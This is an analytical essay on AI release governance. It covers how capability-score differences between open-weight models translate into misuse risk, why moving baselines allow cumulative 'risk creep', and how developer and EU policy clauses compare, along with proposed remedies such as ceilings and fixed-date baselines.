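A difference in scores, however precise, doesn't directly measure a difference in risk. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each has the same independent chance of success. If that chance is 90%, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a new model raises the chance per step by 3 points, to 93%, overall success rises by 13 points, to 48%. A seemingly strict 5-point margin would allow a rise from 90% to 95% per step, which takes overall success from 35% to 60%.

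The effect depends heavily on the starting point. Going from 43% to 46% per step almost doubles the chance of overall success, but that chance rises only from 0.02% to 0.04%. The effect also depends on whether the attacker can try again. If the attacker notices each failure and can attempt every step twice, raising per-step success from 90% to 93% increases overall success only from 90% to 95%. And if a novice almost always fails at one laboratory step, improvements in the other nine hardly matter. Developers should therefore report scores for each type of task as well as an average, and say which steps they think limit attackers.

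Risk also depends on how many people try:

expected successful attacks = number of attackers × attempts by each × chance of success per attempt

Suppose that 20 groups can run the existing open model and 200 can run a new, smaller model that is equally capable. If each group attempts one attack with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 2, an increase that no test score would show.

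A cheaper model can matter in the same way. If the existing model solves 47% of tasks at $10 per attempt and the new one solves 46% at $1, the cost per success falls from about $21 to about $2. An attacker who can recognise a success would much prefer the new model, even though it scores one percentage point lower.

An average score also doesn't show how reliably a model solves each task. A model that scores 46% might solve the same 46% of tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it might have a 46% chance of solving each task. With ten attempts per task, the first model would still solve 46% of the tasks, but the second would solve nearly all of them. Testers can tell the two apart by running each task several times and reporting both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once.

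The main difficulty in inferring risk from scores is that nobody tests the real attack. OpenAI describes most of its gpt-oss tests as "benign proxies", harmless tasks that stand in for the steps most likely to stop an attacker. This is sensible, but no one has measured how much a point on such a test changes the chance of a real attack, and no one could ethically run the experiment. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI testers, warns that automated marking can make the problem worse because evaluators may increasingly choose tasks that a computer can easily mark.

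Stand-in tasks can overstate or understate uplift. Written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice at the bench, as Active Site's laboratory trial suggests. But a test of finding mistakes in protocols leaves out planning and obtaining materials, where a model might help more. A difference in scores therefore supports a claim only about uplift on the tested tasks. A claim about risk needs a separate argument about attackers, costs and the steps the tests leave out, and the developer should write out that argument so that others can dispute it.

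### A reporting checklist

The developer in the example could honestly report: "After the same fine-tuning, our model scored 46% and the best open model 47%, on 52 questions. The results rule out only a lead of more than about 9 points. We set a margin of 5 points in advance, so we have not shown that the release adds no material uplift." This is less reassuring than "comparable to existing open models", but a reader can check it.

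Such reports are rare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting biological and chemical tests. Reed and colleagues applied them to three model reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of the time: Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's on o3, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. None included full details of elicitation or a concrete account of what results would have changed its conclusions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, only the Gemini report gave confidence intervals, and it was the only one without a human baseline.

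*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit for stating whether the developer registered its interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. A developer could register an equivalence margin by emailing it to an outside reviewer before testing begins. Without such a record, outsiders can't check a private margin, a weakness METR also found in OpenAI's unpublished thresholds. For open models, the standard also calls for a forecast of how performance might improve over the next 12 to 24 months as people outside the company find better ways to use the weights.

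The table lists what a report on a fine-tuned open model should contain and how a reader can notice what is missing.

| Item | What to report | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparators and dates | The name and version of each model, when it became available, and when the testers last checked for newer ones | "Existing open models" without names, or a comparator that a stronger release had already overtaken |
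| Elicitation given to each | Training, tools, number of attempts and handling of refusals, for the comparators as well as the new model | Pages on the new model's fine-tuning and a line or less on the comparators |
| Margin set beforehand | The number, the reason for it, and who received it before testing | "Negligible" or "comparable" without a number, or a margin just above the observed lead |
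| Intervals | The number of questions and attempts, and an interval for the difference that covers the choice of questions | Scores without any range, or "not significant" offered as proof that two models are equal |
| More than one baseline | At least the best open model, fine-tuned alike, and a group of people without AI | A single comparison in the summary, often with the strongest closed model |
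| Absolute level | The model's own score, the threshold that applies, and how often it succeeds on repeated attempts | Only differences, ratios or rankings, from which nobody can work out the score |

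## What to do when the baseline keeps rising

A developer can carefully compare a new model with the best open model, report the results in full, and still add to a danger that no single report shows. Once the new model's weights are public, it may be the best open model, and the next developer will use it as the baseline.

### How small increases add up

Consider a rule that allows a release if the new model scores at most m points above the best open model. If the best open model scores C₀ today and every later release uses the whole margin, then after n releases:

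highest permitted score = C₀ + n × m

Because the number of releases is unlimited, the permitted score can keep rising until it reaches the test's maximum. For example, suppose the best open model scores 60% and the margin is 3 points. Ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last. Each can truthfully report that its release added no material uplift by the agreed standard. The best open model now scores 90%, and nobody had to decide whether a 30-point increase was acceptable.

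| Rule | Highest score after 5 releases | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 points above the current best open model | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| At most 1 point above it | 65% | 70% | 90% |
| At most 3 points above it, and never above 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| At most 3 points above the original 60%, permanently | 63% | 63% | 63% |

A smaller margin only slows the baseline's rise, and perhaps not by much. If the margin falls from 3 points to 1, a developer can publish three intermediate versions instead of one and gain the same 3 points over the year. An absolute ceiling stops the rise no matter how many versions developers release. A fixed baseline with a margin also works as a ceiling, as the last row shows, but its height depends on the baseline's date rather than on a judgement about what is dangerous.

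The same gain in score can also add much more risk when the baseline is higher. In the earlier example of a ten-step attack, going from 60% to 63% success per step raises the chance of overall success by about 0.4 percentage points, while going from 87% to 90% raises it by about 10. A margin that was harmless at the start of the series may be far too large by the end.

Noise makes the baseline rise faster. If luck has added 3 points to the best open model's score, a 3-point margin above that score permits a true increase of 6 points, and this can happen again at the next release.

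### The dispute over fixed and moving baselines

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts two ways of setting a baseline. Under a static historical standard, developers permanently fix the acceptable level of risk at one date, such as 2023. Under a marginal assessment, they count only the risk a model adds to what is already possible. The Forum warns that marginal assessments may lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases compound although none crosses a threshold.

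OpenAI gave a similar warning in its study of gpt-oss, even though marginal comparisons had counted for more in that release than in its earlier ones. It asked developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of open releases doesn't push the frontier to High or Critical without any single clear jump. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also warn that small increases can compound into a substantial one. The Forum, OpenAI, and Tse and colleagues all describe how this creep could happen, but none of them estimates how much has already happened.

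The baseline can also rise in one jump. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored far higher than its predecessor on Moonshot's exploit test, but it needed no margin above the baseline because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already public and had scored higher. A purely marginal rule therefore allows even a careful developer to release a model as risky as the riskiest one already available.

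The case for a moving baseline starts from the point that withholding a new model does little to stop attackers if they can already download an equally capable one, because they will use that instead. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. Withholding it would still deprive researchers of a model they could examine from the inside, and defenders of one they could adapt and run on their own machines.

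The Forum argues that a fixed baseline could also handicap the developers who respect it if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. Safeguards cost money, and OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If customers leave for a cheaper and less careful competitor, a strict policy could lower the average level of protection.

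*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives an example of this uneven restraint. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general ability, so R1 may well have been less dangerous in biology. Still, DeepSeek gave away a model that looked broadly similar to one Anthropic was restricting on safety grounds.

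Old baselines also become less informative. The Forum notes that real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. And once most new models help a novice more than the tools of 2021 did, comparing them with those tools no longer shows which release deserves the most attention.

These are good arguments about one release at a time, but the argument from existing downloads supports less than its users often claim. If the best open model scores 60% and a new one scores 63%, attackers can already get a model that scores 60%, but the new release gives them 3 more points, and creep is the accumulation of such gains. The argument strictly justifies only a margin of zero. No test can establish that two models are exactly equal, so a workable margin has to be above zero, which lets some increase through.

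The argument about penalties is harder to answer, because a developer that holds back alone may achieve little and lose customers whichever baseline is used. That is a reason to want the same rule for everyone, but it isn't evidence that the level open models have reached is safe.

### Models that nobody can download yet

A model that a rival has only announced is a poor baseline, even for a developer in a hurry, because attackers can't use it yet and the rival may delay or alter it before release. In 2025, OpenAI announced an open-weight model and then delayed it over safety concerns, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Moonshot altered K3.1 Pro before release by filtering its training data.

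A better version of the argument is that a rival will release an equal model soon, so releasing now only brings the harm forward. If the model's availability leads to a extra successful attacks per month, and an equal model would otherwise appear after T months:

added harm = a × T

At 0.02 attacks per month, releasing a model 4 months before an equal one would have appeared adds 0.08 expected attacks. If no equal model would have appeared for ten years, the same release adds 2.4. So the argument that an equal model would soon appear anyway can greatly reduce the estimated harm, provided the forecast is right.

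The average wait depends heavily on the unlikely slow cases, though. If there is a 70% chance that the rival releases in 4 months and a 30% chance that no equal model appears for 24 months, the expected wait is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 10 months. A developer who used only the most likely 4-month wait would underestimate the added harm by more than half.

The formula also counts every month equally, though the first months may be the worst because defenders have had the least time to prepare. And it holds the rival's release date fixed. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that other developers can build on them with less computing, money and time. A release may therefore speed up the next one. If each of ten releases follows the previous one 4 months sooner than it otherwise would, the tenth arrives 40 months early.

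A simple way to check claims of this kind is to wait. If the rival's model really is six weeks away, the wait will confirm that and the developer will lose little. If the developer replies that being first is too valuable to give up, it expects those six weeks to matter to its users, and they could matter to attackers too.

The argument becomes circular when developers cite one another's planned releases. Suppose the best open model scores 70%, and developers A and B each have an unpublished model that scores 80%. Each says the other is about to release. Both then publish and report no uplift over the other's model, but the best open models now score 10 points higher than if both developers had held back.

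Developer A's claim that developer B will publish anyway might be true by itself, and so might B's claim about A. If B will publish regardless, A's decision changes little. But B's plan may depend on A's, in which case neither release was inevitable. Developers can avoid this circular reasoning by including in the baseline only models that people can download on the day of the decision.

That rule doesn't prevent a slower form of the same problem, in which each developer uses the previous developer's published model as its baseline. To address this, every report could trace its baseline back to the last open model that someone judged against an absolute standard. The tenth developer in the earlier series would then have to report that its model is 3 points above the ninth and 30 points above the last one judged that way.

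### When better tools raise old scores

The baseline can rise even if nobody releases a new model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe how repeated reasoning and training on a few examples can lift a model well above its advertised capability. They also cite an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers supplied a relevant textbook or paper. A better search tool may therefore help even a model whose developer filtered the training data.

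Suppose an open model scored 60% when it came out and scores 70% today with newer tools. For marginal uplift, 70% is the right baseline, because attackers have the newer tools too. But if new models may exceed the baseline by up to 3 points, the highest permitted score has risen from 63% to 73%. A new model that scores 73% with the same tools adds 3 points, but attackers can now score 13 points higher than at the first test. The new model's developer isn't responsible for the other 10 points, but they still count toward a ceiling on total capability, since an attacker benefits from all 13.

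Re-scoring can also introduce bias, since a developer can put more work into the old model than into its own new one. Casper and colleagues report that the field has no standard procedure for testing modified models, and that results vary with the training data and settings. Testers should therefore give both models the same new tools and publish the old model's original score beside its new score.

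The decision to release a model should also account for future tools. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge later, and it reassesses when methods improve. A reassessment can lead to stronger safeguards on a closed model, but for an open model it can only inform later releases, so the developer has to leave room for future gains before release. If the ceiling is 75% and tools are likely to add 10 points over the next two years, the model should score no more than 65% at release.

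### Clauses about other developers' models

Several policies already include a moving comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company require weaker safeguards if another developer acts without comparable ones. The public announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, refers to a competitor that "releases" a system without such safeguards, but the clause itself covers one that might "develop or release" it. A model that exists only inside another company could therefore be enough to start the process, although attackers can't use it unless they steal it.

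Besides meeting the conditions on overall risk, public notice and stronger safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and share information to show that its own safeguards are stronger. OpenAI says it included the safeguard comparison to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The clause still drew criticism within days (Fortune, 2025).

The conditions stop two developers with the same clause from undercutting each other, because each must stay above the other, but both can still weaken their safeguards toward the level of a third developer that has almost none. If that developer publishes open weights, an attacker can remove the model's safeguards, so a closed model can be "more protective" with very little effort.

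The main remaining constraint is therefore the condition on overall risk, which has the weakness of any marginal test. Several adjustments could each be too small to count as meaningful when measured from the situation after the previous one, and OpenAI sets no limit on their total effect. In principle, the clause permits such a series, although each adjustment would have to be public. The adjustments would reduce the required safeguards but not the model's rating, since the 2021 baseline keeps a High model High. For open weights this distinction may not matter much, because a developer that requires fewer safeguards may be able to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

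The same framework includes another moving comparison that has received less attention. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the four things it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, along with public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI has no separate duty to announce how much this changed the decision, so competitors' models could influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

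The Frontier Model Forum describes two similar provisions as they stood in June 2025. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent measures. This provision relies on a version of the argument that other developers will soon reach the same capabilities anyway. In return, Anthropic promised to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer and to advocate for regulation. Google could adjust its security levels for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

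Google's condition is stricter than availability alone because it requires a clean track record. But for open models, a clean record is weak evidence of safety, because developers can't see how people use private copies and an attack may take months to prepare.

The European Union's provision, which works differently, is in the Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter offers developers of the most advanced models a way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs on *AI Act Documents*. Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators assess a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they may skip this if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if reasonable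 efforts to find an evaluator fail. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that signatories also need not publish summaries for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out the main conditions. The reference model must already have been shown to comply with the Code, and the developer must then show similarity through comparable benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. Developers usually have this information only about their own models.

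Unlike OpenAI's clause, which responds to an unsafe model, the EU exemption requires a safe reference model. A recklessly released model therefore can't serve as the EU reference, however many people have downloaded it. The exemption also removes some scrutiny without raising the acceptable level of risk.

The exemption could still produce a chain if "shown to comply" is read loosely. Suppose model A passes the full process and model B is exempted because it resembles A. If model C could then be exempted because it resembles B, small differences would accumulate, and outside evaluators might never see the result. But B has been shown only to resemble a compliant model, which is weaker evidence than A's full assessment. On the stricter and more natural reading, C has to be compared with A, so every exempt model is at most one step from a fully assessed one.

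| Rule | What the other model must be | What the developer may then do | Could comparisons form a chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause | High or Critical, without comparable safeguards | Require weaker safeguards | Yes, with a public announcement each time |
| Anthropic's clause (June 2025) | Past a threshold or about to pass it, without equivalent safeguards | Reconsider its required safeguards | Yes, and the other model need not have passed the threshold yet |
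| Google's provision (June 2025) | Widely available, with no demonstrated part in severe harm | Adjust its security levels | Yes, until someone traces a severe harm to such a model |
| EU Code's exemption | Already shown to comply | Skip outside evaluation and public summaries | No, if the reference itself went through the full process |

For open-weight models, the EU's comparison should also cover the two models after malicious fine-tuning, because models that score the same at release can differ once an attacker has retrained them.

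### What each remedy costs

The table applies five remedies to the ten releases over which the best open model's score rose from 60% to 90%. The ceiling, the allowance and the other numbers are invented.

| Remedy | Effect on the series | Main cost | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date baseline beside the current one | All ten may go ahead, but the last must report +30 beside +3 | Repeated tests of an old comparator | OpenAI (2021) and Anthropic (2023, as of June 2025) rate models against a fixed date |
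| Absolute ceiling of 75% | Five go ahead and the sixth, at 78%, does not | Lost benefits, and customers lost to developers without a ceiling | Tse and colleagues recommend red lines |
| Cumulative allowance of 10 points | Three go ahead and the fourth, at +12, needs a full review | A shared record, and a race to use the allowance | No company in the Forum's survey |
| Review after every three releases | Reviewers see +9 at the first review and can stop there | Staff time, and releases between reviews are permanent | Tse and colleagues recommend periodic review |
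| Adjustment for better defences | If defences justify a ceiling of 81%, seven go ahead | Evidence that the defences work | Tse and colleagues include it in their thresholds |

Reporting a fixed-date baseline takes the least work of these options. Open models suit it well because the weights of a 2024 model will be the same in 2030, and anyone can run them on a new test. The invented developer from the previous section could report that its model is 1 point behind the best open model and perhaps 15 points ahead of the best one from two years earlier. Readers would then see the progress over two years as well as the comparison with the current best. The 15-point lead isn't enough to base a decision on by itself, though, and an old test stops being useful once every model scores near 100%.

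Of these remedies, only an absolute ceiling, such as the red lines of Tse and colleagues, limits the level directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, also rules out deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures reduce it. That limit depends on OpenAI's judgement of what is acceptable, which is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

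A ceiling is harder to defend when an open model above it is already public. Holding back an equal model then adds little safety and gives up real benefits. An exception could cover only models that score clearly below the one already available, for example by at least 5 points after the same fine-tuning. Such models can't raise the best open score, and testing can show a clear shortfall but not exact equality. The exception should not extend to a model that runs on much cheaper hardware, since that could give the same ability to many more people.

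A ceiling can also leave room for limited access. Tse and colleagues suggest staged release or access for vetted researchers when a model is too risky for unrestricted publication but below a red line. The Centre for Future Generations proposes similar arrangements for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. This makes restraint less of a burden for researchers, but not for a company whose business depends on free downloads.

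A cumulative allowance limits the total increase over a period, whoever causes it. It works only if developers share one allowance. If ten developers each had their own 10-point allowance, the total increase could reach 100 points. But a shared allowance rewards whoever releases first, because the others then have less left. Somebody also has to keep the record, decide which test counts, and settle disputes between companies in different countries. It would be safer for an exhausted allowance to trigger a full assessment than an automatic ban, because the choice of 10 points rather than 9 or 11 is arbitrary.

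Periodic review is more flexible. Tse and colleagues ask developers to check whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate threshold for release. They also want new tests after any material change in a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A yearly review could easily be too slow, given that K3.1 Pro came out three months after K3 and scored 47.7 points higher on Moonshot's test. Starting a review whenever scores rise by a set number of points would keep up better. Reviewers can also raise a threshold for commercial reasons, so they should publish their reasons and include people from outside the company.

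The Forum suggests another partial remedy: developers promise to keep their standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's and to share enough information for others to check. This would discourage a company from adopting weaker standards than its competitors, but it wouldn't stop them all from weakening their standards together, because the required level would fall too.

Better defences are the most principled reason to let a threshold rise. An attack might succeed only if the attacker completes the technical work and the defences then fail. If better models raise the chance of completing the work from 10% to 20%, while better defences cut their failure rate from 40% to 20%, the attack's overall chance of success stays at 4%. Tse and colleagues account for this in their framework by weighing what a release makes possible against what society can absorb. Open models can also improve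 defences, for instance by helping a company find flaws in its own software.

The adjustment has to follow the evidence, and defenders need time to act. A patch protects nobody until people install it, and screening DNA orders helps only where suppliers do it. The Centre for Future Generations argues that preparation must reinforce, not replace, efforts to govern AI. Resilience also varies by country, while the weights are available everywhere, so a developer that raises its ceiling because one country has good defences also exposes countries without them.
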